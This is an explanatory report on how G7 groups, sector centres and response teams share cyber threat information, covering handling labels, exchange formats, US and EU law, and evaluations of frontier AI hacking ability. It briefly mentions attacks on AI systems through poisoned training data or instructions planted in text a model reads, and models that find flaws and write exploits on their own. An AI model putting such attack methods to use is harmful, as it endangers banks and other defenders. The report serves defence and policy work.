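# Information sharing among cyber security expert groups about frontier AI threats: how it works and what makes it effective

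## The groups that share cyber threat information and what the G7 asked of them

Cyber threat information sharing is the exchange of warnings about software flaws and attacks among organisations that defend computer systems. These include government agencies, central banks, bank supervisors, private companies and the incident response teams that receive reports of attacks and help to handle them. Attackers reuse their tools and most organisations run much the same software, so what one victim or researcher learns can protect thousands of others if they hear of it soon enough. Much of the exchange crosses borders because the same software is used, and the same attackers operate, in many countries.

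Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time, put this practice under strain. In *When machines attack*, a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Yong (2026) called them a "game changer" for cyber threats. They can find critical vulnerabilities (weaknesses an attacker can use) on their own, write working exploits (code that uses a weakness to attack) and carry out multi-step operations. As a result, sophisticated attacks take less expertise and time than before. The same abilities help defenders find flaws and respond to incidents faster.

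### The request from Evian

The leaders of the G7 (the United States, Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Italy and Canada, with the European Union) met in Evian, France, in June 2026. In their *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), dated 17 June, they cited "the recent developments regarding frontier artificial intelligence models" and asked that the G7 Cyber Expert Group, "as appropriate, enhance information sharing and identify best practices".

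The whole request is one sentence in a statement on the world economy. The words "as appropriate" let the group decide how much to do. The leaders set no deadline, asked for no report back and gave the group no new powers. They also did not specify whether the authorities should share information with each other or with banks, or whether authorities or banks should share it with the companies that build the models. "Best practices" could mean good ways of sharing information or good ways of defending a bank. The group could probably meet the request with a few meetings and a list of recommendations.

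The *G7 Finance Ministers' and Central Bank Governors' communiqué* (2026) of 19 May, issued a month before Evian, reported that the Cyber Expert Group was already mapping the cyber risks and opportunities of AI and working, "where appropriate, to enhance information sharing and identify best practices". At Evian, the leaders repeated the second half of this almost word for word and left out the mapping. Their sentence is therefore best read as political backing for work in progress.

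At a press conference on 19 May, Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, tied the agreement on information exchange to "frontier AI models such as Mythos", according to Mondo Visione's *Discussions On The Second Day Of The G7 Finance Ministers* (2026). Mythos is a model from the American company Anthropic. At Evian, the leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to such models, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*.

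### The G7 Cyber Expert Group

The Cyber Expert Group covers the financial sector only. It advises the G7's finance ministers and central bank governors, and its members come from the G7's financial authorities, according to the British government's collection page *G7 Cyber Expert Group* (2025). These are the finance ministries, central banks, bank supervisors and market regulators that took part in the group's latest exercise. The members know a great deal about how a cyber attack could spread through the payment system. They mostly do not run the teams that analyse malicious code or receive reports of new software flaws, so they tend to get technical warnings second-hand.

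The group is best known for its "Fundamental Elements", a series of short papers on cyber security in finance. The finance ministers and central bank governors issued the original set of eight high-level, non-binding elements, including information sharing, in October 2016. The elements "serve as the building blocks" for a firm's own strategy, in wording quoted by Defense Daily's *G7 Issues Fundamental Elements Of Cyber Security For Financial Sector*. Later papers covered penetration testing, outside suppliers, exercises and ransomware. National supervisors can build the elements into their own rules but don't have to.

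In September 2025, the group published a statement on AI (G7 Cyber Expert Group, 2025). The group described how AI can help defenders, for instance by spotting odd network traffic or ranking which flaws to patch first, and how it can help attackers with phishing, malware and exploit development. It also warned that attackers can target AI systems themselves, by corrupting a model's training data or planting instructions in the text a model reads. The group put seven questions to financial institutions, including whether their incident response plans cover AI-enhanced attacks, and advised authorities to keep in touch with technology firms to track what AI can do.

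The statement's description of exploits has become dated. The group wrote only that AI techniques "can assist attackers" by speeding up reconnaissance, which "could lead to increased effectiveness of attacks". A year later, Yong was describing models that develop exploits autonomously. The group also encouraged collaboration and dialogue only in general terms. It created no channel for sharing information, named no contact points, and did not advise authorities on what to pass on, or to whom, after learning that a model had found a flaw in banking software. The group wrote that the statement "does not set guidance or regulatory expectations", and repeated that sentence in its January paper on quantum computers and encryption (G7 Cyber Expert Group, 2026).

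The 2025 statement is marked TLP:CLEAR, a handling label that means anyone may pass the text on. Information that members share with each other under stricter labels is not public, and it may well be more useful than what they publish.

### The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, which is separate from the similarly named Cyber Expert Group, brings together the G7's national cyber security agencies. Italy started it during its G7 presidency, and it first met in Rome in May 2024, according to ANSSI's *The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group*. ANSSI, the French agency, took over the chair on 1 January 2026. In the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Chairs' statement on G7 Cybersecurity Working Group meeting* (2025), the two Canadian chairs wrote that the members are the heads of the national agencies or people in equivalent roles. The chairs called the group a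 "community of practice", listed the exchange of threat analysis among its aims, and agreed to explore joint technical advisories. Such advisories would be more concrete than anything in the Cyber Expert Group's published work on AI.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) met in Paris on 27 May, three weeks before the Evian summit, and made advanced AI one of its four priorities for the year. The others were encryption that can withstand quantum computers, telecommunications, and small and medium-sized firms. The agencies wrote in their declaration that attackers were already using large language models as weapons and that AI systems had become valuable targets. They recommended a "software bill of materials" for AI, which lists a system's components so that its owner can quickly check whether a newly found flaw affects it. The group had published minimum contents for such a list in mid-May,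 after negotiations led by Germany and Italy.

The passage closest to the Evian request is about patching. The agencies wrote that "AI-assisted vulnerability discovery" makes both software security and "smart, efficient patching to target the most critical vulnerabilities" more important. If models find flaws faster than anyone can fix them, defenders have to choose which to fix, and they choose better when somebody tells them which flaws attackers are using. The agencies did not make this connection to information sharing themselves, and the declaration contains no procedure for passing on what a frontier model has found.

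In June 2026 the G7 leaders addressed their request to the financial authorities, but the agencies that handle most of the technical material belonged to another group. The leaders seem to have noticed this gap. Directly after the request, they encouraged "further dialogue between cybersecurity agencies and relevant institutions in existing G7 groups".

### What has followed since June

As of early December 2026, the Cyber Expert Group appears not to have answered the request publicly. Its only known release since Evian describes an exercise it finished on 18 May, before the summit, in which the financial authorities simulated a large cyber attack on all G7 countries at once. The U.S. Department of the Treasury (2026) and the Bank of Canada (2026) both published the release, which lists "timely information sharing" as a priority and does not mention frontier AI. The only entry on AI in the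 group's list of recent publications is still the September 2025 statement.

The G7 finance ministers and central bank governors met in Bangkok in October and discussed how frontier models affect cyber risk in finance and how to strengthen "collective preparedness", according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *G7*, which cites the French presidency's communiqué. Katayama announced that they also plan joint exercises on AI-driven attacks, according to Colliander's *AI-attacker mot banker ökar* (2026).

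Four days later, on 20 October, the G7's digital ministers met online. A Japanese news account, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026), describes the chair's statement. The chair wrote that G7 members need a coordinated and convergent approach to sharing information about the risks and incidents of frontier models. A footnote lists four existing G7 channels: a digital and technology working group, the Cybersecurity Working Group, the Cyber Expert Group on the finance side and the Ise-Shima Cyber Group on the foreign ministries' side. As one option, the ministers considered a dedicated high-level group to coordinate across these channels, especially when a serious incident develops quickly, but they have not decided to create it. They were considering this fifth body four months after Evian, which suggests that there was still little dialogue between the existing four,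 though a news account of a chair's statement is weak evidence of what officials do week by week.

The United States takes over the G7 presidency from France in January 2027 and will then also chair the Cybersecurity Working Group. Francis Brooke of the Treasury has promised to deepen "practical cooperation through the G7 Cyber Expert Group".

### Other kinds of sharing group

The G7 bodies mostly exchange policy and assessments, while day-to-day warnings travel through older and larger networks. The table lists the main types of these networks, with one or two examples of each.

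| Group | Members | Purpose | What passes through it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes cyber security agencies | National agencies of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand | Close cooperation between governments that already share intelligence | Secret threat intelligence; joint public advisories |
| FIRST (Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams) | Hundreds of response teams in governments, companies and universities worldwide | To help teams find and trust each other, and to maintain common standards | Contacts, traces of attacks, technical methods |
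| CSIRTs Network | The response teams of EU member states, and the team that serves the EU's own institutions | Joint handling of incidents that affect several member states | Incident details, vulnerabilities, requests for help |
| FS-ISAC (Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center) | Banks, insurers, payment firms and other financial companies | Early warning within one sector | Traces of attacks, incident accounts, advice on defence |
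| Groups of companies, such as the Cyber Threat Alliance and the Frontier Model Forum | Security vendors in the Alliance; AI developers in the Forum | To pool what each company sees through its own products | Traces of attacks in the Alliance; weaknesses, threats and worrying capabilities of AI models in the Forum |

The groups' memberships overlap, and a single warning can pass through several of them. Suppose the Canadian agency learns of a flaw in software that banks use. It can tell its four Five Eyes partners the same day and publish an advisory with them. FS-ISAC can then forward the advisory to its members with notes on which banking systems are at risk. But only three G7 countries belong to the Five Eyes, so the other four, Japan, Germany, France and Italy, would have to hear of the flaw by another route or wait for the advisory.

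On 22 June, five days after the Evian statement, officials from the Five Eyes countries called for urgent action against AI-assisted hacking, according to Reuters' *'Five Eyes' intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber* (2026). In their warning, which New Zealand's NCSC published as *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action*, they judged that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years" (quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes*, 2026). A general warning like this may persuade a company board to spend money, but an engineer needs more specific information to know which machine to repair.

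### Four kinds of information

**Vulnerabilities.** A vulnerability report describes a weakness in a product, how to trigger it and, if possible, how to remove it. Until a fix exists, attackers could use the same report, so finders usually tell the product's maker privately and publish only after a fix or an agreed delay. This practice is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. During the delay, or embargo, everyone who knows about the weakness has to keep it secret. Telling more people lets more defenders prepare but also makes a leak more likely. Zero-days, which are flaws the maker does not yet know about, are the most sensitive case.

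**Indicators and attack methods.** An indicator is a technical trace that others can search for, such as the internet address of an attacker's server or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. Machines can exchange millions of indicators, but attackers can easily change them by renting another server or altering a few bytes of the file. A description of the attacker's method (how they got in and moved between machines) stays useful for longer, but a person usually has to read it and turn it into a defence.

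**Evaluations of what AI models can do.** These are results of tests in which a model tries to find flaws, write exploits or break into a practice network. They concern attacks that may come, whereas indicators come from attacks under way. The developers hold most of the results, along with a few government institutes. This is the newest of the four kinds, and the older networks have the least routine for handling it. A response team knows what to do with a malicious address, but it is much less clear what a bank supervisor should do on learning that a new model succeeds at some hacking test twice as often as the last one.

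An incident report describes a past attack, including what the attacker did, what damage it caused and how the victim recovered. Victims have reason to keep this information private, since a report can bring lawsuits, bad press or regulatory scrutiny. Several legal regimes therefore require them to report, at least to the authorities. Good reports take time to write because in the first days the victim often does not know what happened.

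The leaders wrote only "information" in the Evian request, so it can be read as covering all four kinds or any one of them. A practice that suits one kind can do harm with another. For example, sharing quickly and widely is right for a malicious address but could be disastrous for a zero-day.

### What counts as effective

Sharing is effective for defence only if the information is new to the recipient, correct, timely and acted on.

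Whether a warning is new depends on who receives it. A large bank that pays for several commercial threat feeds may already have nearly everything its sector centre sends, while a small one may have none of it. Missed attacks do damage, but so do false indicators, which can lead a hospital to block a server its own laboratory uses. Staff also stop reading warnings after too many false alarms.

Timeliness involves the recipient's speed as well as the sender's. Count in days from the moment a flaw becomes public. If a warning arrives on day *w*, the repair takes *r* days and the attack comes on day *a*, the warning helps only if

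*w* + *r* < *a*.

Take a bank that needs 14 days to test and install a patch, and attackers who start using the flaw on day 20. A warning on day 5 is good enough, because the bank finishes on day 19. A warning on day 10 comes too late by four days. Now let the attackers have a frontier model, and suppose that it gives them a working exploit by day 3. The warning would have to arrive more than 11 days *before* the flaw became public. Faster sharing after publication cannot achieve that. The bank must either repair faster or hear of the flaw during the embargo, with the risk of leaks that this brings. (The figures are invented; how far AI has really shortened the interval is a matter for measurement.)

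The last condition, action, is the hardest to observe. For a vulnerability, action means applying a patch or a workaround, and for an indicator, it means searching the logs. For an evaluation of an AI model, it might mean that a supervisor gives banks less time to install urgent patches. When the action works, no attack succeeds, so it is hard to tell afterwards whether the warning protected a bank or no attack was coming. Sharing bodies can easily count their members, alerts and meetings, but these counts don't show whether any of the four conditions was met. To find out, someone has to follow the warning to the recipient and compare what happened there with what would have happened without it.

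## How a warning crosses borders: membership, handling rules, formats and law

A warning about a software flaw passes from the researcher who finds it to the banks that run the software through a chain of groups, each with its own rules on who may join, what members must do and how they may use the information they receive. *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Governance Structures* (Sedenberg and Dempsey, 2018) draws on interviews with 16 practitioners and experts and sorts the American groups into seven models. These range from government programmes and industry centres to secretive circles of vetted individuals, open platforms and paid services. A few choices account for most of the differences between them.

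### Who gets in

In some groups, members are institutions rather than individuals. A finance ministry or central bank in the G7 Cyber Expert Group, for example, keeps its place when its representative changes. The group's co-chairs come from the US Treasury and the Bank of England, and the US Department of the Treasury's *G7 Cyber Expert Group Publishes Fundamental Elements of Collective Cyber Incident Response* (2025) describes it as a "platform for information sharing, cooperation, and incident response" as well as a policy body. No one has to vouch for an institution such as the Bank of England, but a new official is a stranger to the other members, and the group probably loses some of the trust the previous official built.

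Other groups admit individuals. In OpSec Trust, a vetted circle of security specialists that Sedenberg and Dempsey describe, members keep their membership when they change jobs. Bodies like the U.S. Secret Service's Electronic Crimes Task Forces fall between these two types and admit anyone an existing member refers.

Personal trust is hard to extend to a large group. FS-ISAC, the financial sector's information-sharing centre, began among New York banks whose security staff knew each other and whose employers depended on each other's trades. By October 2017 it had 7,000 members, and eight of the largest U.S. banks had formed their own sub-group, one of about two dozen in or around the centre.

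A trustworthy member can still be hacked, so vetting members when they join is also not enough. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) addresses this risk for reports of exploited flaws. A national response team may delay sending a report to another country's team if an attack has cast doubt on that team's ability to keep information confidential, or if it has good reason to think that team's security is inadequate. It may wait until the other team has fixed the problem.

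### A hub or direct exchange

A hub receives information from every member and redistributes it. If members exchange information directly instead, *n* members need up to *n*(*n* − 1)/2 separate relationships. For 30 members, that is up to 435, compared with 30 through a hub. A hub can also merge duplicate reports, check claims and remove victims' names.

A hub adds an extra handover and creates a single store of secrets that attackers would want to read. The Commission's regulation lets national teams stop sending reports through the EU's new reporting platform if someone breaks into it. A hub can also be one-way in practice. For example, only the Secret Service sends messages to its task forces' mailing lists, though the material may come from many places.

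Direct exchange is quick between people who know each other, but it misses anyone they don't think to contact. International networks mostly combine hubs with direct exchange. A national agency acts as the hub at home and deals directly with its peers abroad. This is sensible, but it puts at least two agencies between whoever finds a threat in one country and a bank in another.

### Voluntary or compulsory contribution

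Members of a voluntary scheme contribute what is easy and safe to share, and some contribute nothing (free riding). One remedy is reciprocal sharing, the basis of closed groups such as the Cyber Threat Alliance and Facebook's ThreatExchange. But reciprocity doesn't guarantee quality. Mohaisen, Al-Ibrahim and colleagues (2017) point out in *Rethinking Information Sharing for Actionable Threat Intelligence* that a member can send plenty of indicators that are too old to use. A group that only counts submissions won't identify such a member as a free rider.

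Governments can compel reports instead. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) contrasts the two American systems. Voluntary sharing runs continuously and in all directions, and may prevent an incident. Compulsory reporting under a 2022 law is occasional, runs from industry to government, and covers incidents that have already happened. The rule that puts the 2022 law into effect missed its October 2025 deadline and went to the White House for review only this October, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

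### Naming the source

A recipient who knows where a warning came from can judge how far to trust it and can ask questions. But victims have reason to stay anonymous. Several of Sedenberg and Dempsey's interviewees had become reluctant to share information with any U.S. agency after the Snowden leaks, partly because they feared publicity if the sharing became known.

The usual compromise is for the hub to know the source but not tell the members. This works less well in a small sector, where a description such as "a large bank whose payment system failed on Tuesday" identifies the victim as surely as a name would.

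### The Traffic Light Protocol

Organisations often classify documents by schemes that don't match, which makes it hard to share sensitive information quickly with outsiders (Kopriva, 2022, *TLP 2.0 is here*). The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) gives them a common set of labels. A British government centre created it in 1999, according to Help Net Security's *FIRST launches Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 with important updates*, and FIRST, the worldwide forum of response teams, took over its standardisation in 2015. Version 2.0, from August 2022, has four labels, one with a stricter variant. The definitions below come from FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*; the examples are invented.

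| Label | How far the recipient may pass the information | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | No further. In a meeting, only those present may know it | The name of a bank that is still under attack |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | Within the recipient's own organisation, to those who need to know | A flaw with no fix yet |
| TLP:AMBER | As above, and also to the organisation's clients who need to know | The same flaw, when a service provider must protect its customers |
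| TLP:GREEN | To peers and partners in the community, but not through public channels | A description of how a criminal group gets in |
| TLP:CLEAR | To anyone | A public advisory |

The labels' definitions are broader than a newcomer might guess. Unless the sender defines the "community", TLP:GREEN covers the whole cyber security community. An "organisation" can include all the members of a sharing body, so a TLP:AMBER warning sent to FS-ISAC could in principle reach thousands of firms. For a national response team, "clients" include the stakeholders and constituents it serves. A team that receives a foreign warning at TLP:AMBER may therefore tell the banks at risk in its own country, but TLP:AMBER+STRICT does not allow this.

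The labels depend on originator control, the rule that a recipient must get "explicit permission from the source" before sharing more widely than the label allows. Someone who finds a flaw can therefore tell one agency without worrying about where the news will end up. The drawback is delay, because if a warning has passed through three recipients, the request for permission has to go back through all three.

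TLP is a convention, and breaking it carries no legal penalty. It doesn't cover encryption or affect freedom of information laws. It governs only who may know something, so European response teams use a companion scheme, the Permissible Actions Protocol, to set out what recipients may do with the information. These limits matter because some actions, such as connecting to an attacker's server to investigate it, may alert the attacker.

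### Machine formats

Response teams used to send each other emails and spreadsheets, and the recipients had to retype the contents. Three tools now automate much of this.

STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a language for writing the content of a warning. Suppose an attacker uses a server at the made-up address 203.0.113.7. A STIX indicator contains a pattern that matches this address, the start and end dates for using the pattern and, optionally, a confidence score from 0 to 100. It can also carry a handling label and link to separate entries for the malware and the group behind it. A firewall can load the indicator directly.

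TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information) is the protocol for exchanging STIX entries. A TAXII server holds collections of these entries, and members' machines log in over an encrypted web connection to fetch new ones or add their own. TAXII works through a hub or between two peers.

MISP is a free, open-source platform on which people store, discuss and exchange such data. Each organisation can run its own copy, and the copies synchronise. The author of an entry chooses how far it travels: only their own organisation, the community on that server, communities one connection away, all connected communities, or a named list of organisations. In the "one connection away" setting, the software narrows the permission at each hop so that the entry stops spreading. An organisation can also ask another to publish an entry for it, which hides the source. (How useful the data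 in MISP communities turns out to be is something researchers have measured separately.)

FIRST lets the designers of automated systems decide how TLP should work in them. TLP doesn't fully suit these systems, because they can check whether an organisation is on a list but not whether a particular employee needs to know the information.

In the U.S. government's Automated Indicator Sharing programme, a company signs an agreement, sets up a server and connects it to its security equipment. The government's server then automatically sends it indicators, most of which come from government agencies. Congress wanted sharing to be fast, so under the U.S. Code, the heads of all the agencies concerned must unanimously agree to any control that could delay an indicator in the automated channel.

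Automated systems can send an indicator in seconds, but they speed up a report of a new flaw much less. Somebody has to reproduce the flaw, judge how bad it is, decide whom to tell, choose a label that limits sharing and answer requests to share the report more widely. A bank that receives the report then has to find where it runs the software and decide whether blocking it would do more damage than the attack. The National Academies, the American scientific advisory bodies, see a role for AI in synthesising threat information and making sharing more scalable. AI could plausibly shorten the reading and writing, but permission to share is harder to speed up because somebody has to be accountable for giving it.

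### A relay with invented times

In a hypothetical case, a researcher in country A reports a flaw to the national agency there. The agency shares it at TLP:AMBER+STRICT with its partner in country B. The partner tells the financial sector's sharing centre, which tells a bank. The times below are made up. They count from when the first agency receives the report and assume that sending is instant.

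| Who has the warning | What people do with it | Hours | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency in country A | Reproduce the flaw, write it up, choose a label | 20 | 20 |
| Agency in country B | Read it, ask A for permission to tell the financial sector, wait for the answer | 14 | 34 |
| Sector centre | Work out which banking products contain the flaw, write a note | 8 | 42 |
| Bank | Read the note, find the affected machines | 6 | 48 |

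The bank then needs 24 hours to put a workaround in place, so it is safe at hour 72.

If attackers take ten days (240 hours) to start using the flaw, the bank is protected a week before they strike. If they take 12 hours, they strike while the first agency is still reproducing the flaw, 60 hours before the bank is protected. Faster transmission would not help, because the table already assumes that warnings are sent instantly.

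Labelling the warning TLP:AMBER would help a little, because agency B could then tell the sector without asking permission. If that cut the agency's 14 hours to 2, the bank would be safe at hour 60.

The agencies would have to work differently to beat a 12-hour window. Suppose agency A sends an unconfirmed notice after one hour to its partner, the sector centre and the bank at the same time. The bank takes its usual 6 hours to find the machines, then spends 4 hours taking the exposed service offline instead of building a workaround, so it is safe at hour 11. The drawbacks are that the bank will sometimes switch off a service over a report that turns out to be wrong, and many more people will know about the flaw before there is a fix.

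### American law

Company lawyers worry that sharing could expose the company to a lawsuit. The U.S. Congress addressed this worry in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Its central provision, codified in the U.S. Code as *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, lets a company share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with other companies or the federal government for cyber security purposes, regardless of other laws. The company must first remove personal information it knows is unrelated to the threat. Recipients outside the federal government must respect any lawful restriction the sender attaches, which gives originator control some legal backing.

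The shield against lawsuits is in the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024). For sharing that follows the Act's rules, "No cause of action shall lie or be maintained in any court". When the recipient is the federal government, the company has to use the Department of Homeland Security's channel, with exceptions for follow-up conversations and for a regulated firm talking to its own federal regulator. A bank that warns its supervisor is therefore covered. One that rings a contact at another agency may not be, although according to CISA's *NonFederal Entity Sharing Guidance* (2024), the permission to share applies even where the liability shield does not. (CISA here is the U.S. cyber security agency, which has the same initials as the Act.)

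Under other provisions, a company that gives indicators to the government keeps its trade secret protection and legal privilege, and the public can't obtain the indicators through freedom of information requests. Regulators may not use the indicators to punish a company's lawful activities, but they may draw on them when writing cyber security rules.

The Act creates no duty to share a warning or to act on one. Under another section of the U.S. Code, federal agencies may not make their warnings conditional on a company's contributions, so the government cannot require the reciprocity that private groups rely on. The Act's definition of the parties it covers excludes foreign governments, so an American bank that warned the French agency directly would do so without the Act's protections. The bank therefore has a reason to send its warning through Washington, though this adds another handover.

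Congress wrote the Act to last ten years and has since extended it only for short periods. It expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it on 12 November through 30 January 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*. It then lapsed again for three days, until the president signed an extension to the end of September. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, a legal commentary, treats this extension as retroactive to the original expiry. If that is right, companies that shared information during the gaps are now protected, but their lawyers couldn't have promised that at the time.

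A stopgap funding bill then moved the Act's expiry to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). On 8 December, House members introduced another stopgap that would extend it further (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). Banks, utilities and other industries want the protections to run through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Senator Rand Paul has blocked any long renewal that doesn't also ban federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

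It is unclear how much the lapses hurt. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, had not seen "too much change" in sharing, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). His members are security companies that had already agreed to share, so they would probably be among the last to stop. But Daniel suspected that the uncertainty had put off organisations that were thinking of starting. He also wants Congress to add AI to the law's definitions, for example "distillation attacks", in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. He thinks the current wording could already cover much of what AI requires, but a cautious lawyer may not want to be the first to rely on that reading.

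### European law

The EU relies more on legal duties to report. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of hardware and software sold in the EU to report any flaw in their products that they know attackers are using. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), from the EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, sets out the timetable. The maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available.

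The maker's single submission goes to ENISA and, at the same time, to a national response team, normally the one in the country where the maker has its main EU base. That team passes it without delay to its counterparts in the other member states where the product is on sale. This removes one of the handovers in the relay above, at least inside the EU. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, notes that companies have to fill in a web form because the first version of the platform has no interface for their software to use. A maker that picks the wrong national team may have to start again.

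The first team may delay passing a report on, but the Commission has limited the grounds. The danger from spreading the report must outweigh the benefit, handling labels such as TLP must be unable to contain the danger, and one of four further conditions must hold:

- the maker expects to have a fix within 72 hours;
- the report contains enough to build an exploit;
- the team can share a partial version that is enough for the others to protect themselves;
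- the team learned of the flaw while acting as go-between in a coordinated disclosure.

The second condition could let a cautious team justify withholding a large share of the reports it receives. It covers reports that would let even unskilled attackers build an exploit without further research, which the Commission expected to be rare. The condition was drafted in 2025, before the models that worried the G7 appeared. A frontier model that can write exploits from a short description would make such reports common.

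The duty also covers only flaws that attackers are already using. If a frontier model finds a serious flaw in banking software and nobody has exploited it, the software's maker does not have to report it. The Act allows voluntary reports in such cases, but ENISA has left that part of the platform to a later phase.

The EU's NIS2 Directive of 2022 is the legal basis for the CSIRTs Network, through which national response teams cooperate. It makes those teams go-betweens when vulnerabilities are disclosed. Operators of important services, such as energy and health care, must report significant incidents, first within 24 hours and then within 72 hours. Article 29 also allows them to exchange threat information with each other. Because NIS2 is a directive, each member state writes its own version into national law.

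For finance, the main law is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Article 45 allows financial firms to exchange indicators, attack methods and alerts within trusted communities, under rules that protect business secrets, personal data and competition. Firms must tell their supervisors when they join or leave such an arrangement. DORA contains no equivalent of the American immunity from lawsuits, and a European bank's lawyers have to satisfy themselves that its sharing meets DORA's conditions.

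### What still gets in the way

**Classification.** Intelligence agencies often learn of attacks by means they want to keep secret, and can then share what they know only with people who have security clearances, in secure rooms. One American programme gives classified indicators to a few communications and security companies, which use them to protect customers who never see the indicators themselves. Sedenberg and Dempsey name AT&T, CenturyLink, Verizon and Leidos. This works when a telecoms company can block an internet address, but not when each bank has to patch a flaw itself.

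Supervisory secrecy matters more for the G7 Cyber Expert Group, since bank supervisors are among its members. What a supervisor learns about a bank's weaknesses is confidential by law. Under the EU's banking rules, supervisors can share such information with authorities outside the EU only under cooperation agreements and only if the recipients have equivalent secrecy rules. This secrecy protects banks from panics and makes them more willing to be frank. But officials in the group may know of a relevant weakness and be unable to describe it to other members without first checking whether they are allowed to.

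Personal data rules are a smaller obstacle to sharing than many companies think. Internet addresses and email addresses can count as personal data in the EU, but the preamble to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation recognises network security as a legitimate reason to process such data and mentions response teams by name. Sedenberg and Dempsey found that companies subject to European regulation were even more wary of sharing with the U.S. government because they assumed it would violate the regulation. They had some reason to worry, because sending the data outside the EU does need a further legal basis.

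Competition law forbids competitors from coordinating, and a meeting of rival banks can look like coordination. The American Act exempts sharing threat information from antitrust law. Elsewhere, groups usually rely on written rules against discussing prices and business plans.

**China's reporting rule.** Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report flaws to its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them. The rule covers all flaws, whereas the European duty covers only those that attackers are already using. It also bars people from sharing unpublished flaws with any foreign organisation or individual except the product's maker, so a Chinese researcher who finds a flaw in German banking software may tell the German company but not Germany's cyber security agency. Makers must therefore report flaws they may not yet have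 fixed to a government that runs its own hacking operations. Western companies raised a similar objection to the European duty during drafting, and the power to delay reports partly addresses it.

### Small trusted groups or wide release

Small groups are more likely to keep a secret. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking it, independently of the others, the chance that none of *n* recipients leaks it is 0.99 to the power *n*, which is 90% for 10 recipients, 37% for 100 and 5% for 300. (The 1% is invented, and real leaks are not independent.) People also share more in small groups. Mohaisen and colleagues warn that loosening the standard of trust may discourage major members from sharing high-quality information.

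Leaving organizations out of a sharing group first harms those outside it, often small banks that can't afford commercial threat feeds. Mohaisen and colleagues point out that when an outsider isn't trusted enough to be warned, attackers can use its unpatched system to get into the systems of those who were warned. A large bank with a hundred suppliers therefore has an interest in whether those suppliers receive warnings.

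Releasing a warning widely reaches everyone who could act on it, without the sender having to guess who they are. It also reaches attackers, who may well act faster than defenders. The standard compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the warning goes first to those who can fix the problem and later to the public.

Frontier AI strengthens the case for publishing a flaw sooner, but also the case for waiting until the most exposed organisations have patched it. If defenders' models can find the flaw, attackers with similar models can probably find it too, so each extra day of embargo protects less than it used to. But once the flaw is published, attackers who hadn't found it know where to look, and a model can help them turn the fix into an exploit within hours. The best time to publish depends on how quickly attackers can find and exploit flaws with these models in practice.

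## What tests and attack records show about frontier AI

Researchers have two main ways to find out what attackers can do with frontier models. They can give a model hacking tasks in a laboratory, where they see everything it does but usually have nobody defending the target. They can also study real attacks in which people used AI, but then they see only the attackers somebody caught.

### Single hacking tasks

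The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023. Its simplest tests are 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. In each, the model has to find a flaw the testers planted and use it to retrieve a hidden string of text. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a pass rate of 68.6% on the expert-level tasks, higher than any model before it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 71.4% a few weeks later, according to Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues' *A Mythos moment?* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements.

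AISI also estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete alone, using a method explained in its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Testers record or estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then find the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, which they call its time horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon, for example, was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every 8 months, which means it would grow 2.8-fold in a year. By February 2026, AISI had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

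AISI could not tell by how much, because its tasks had become too easy. Only six took experts eight hours or more, the longest took 12, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

The testers had also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) so that they could compare models over time. The limit made little difference to older models, which got stuck early, but AISI later found that recent models can make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens. The news site The Decoder reported that with 50 million tokens, the horizon of the best models rose from about two hours to 14, and it doubled every 40 to 50 days instead of every 67 to 91. Attackers with money can exceed AISI's limit, so the results with more tokens are probably the better guide to what they could do. Those results are also less certain, because 14 hours is longer than any task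 AISI had in May.

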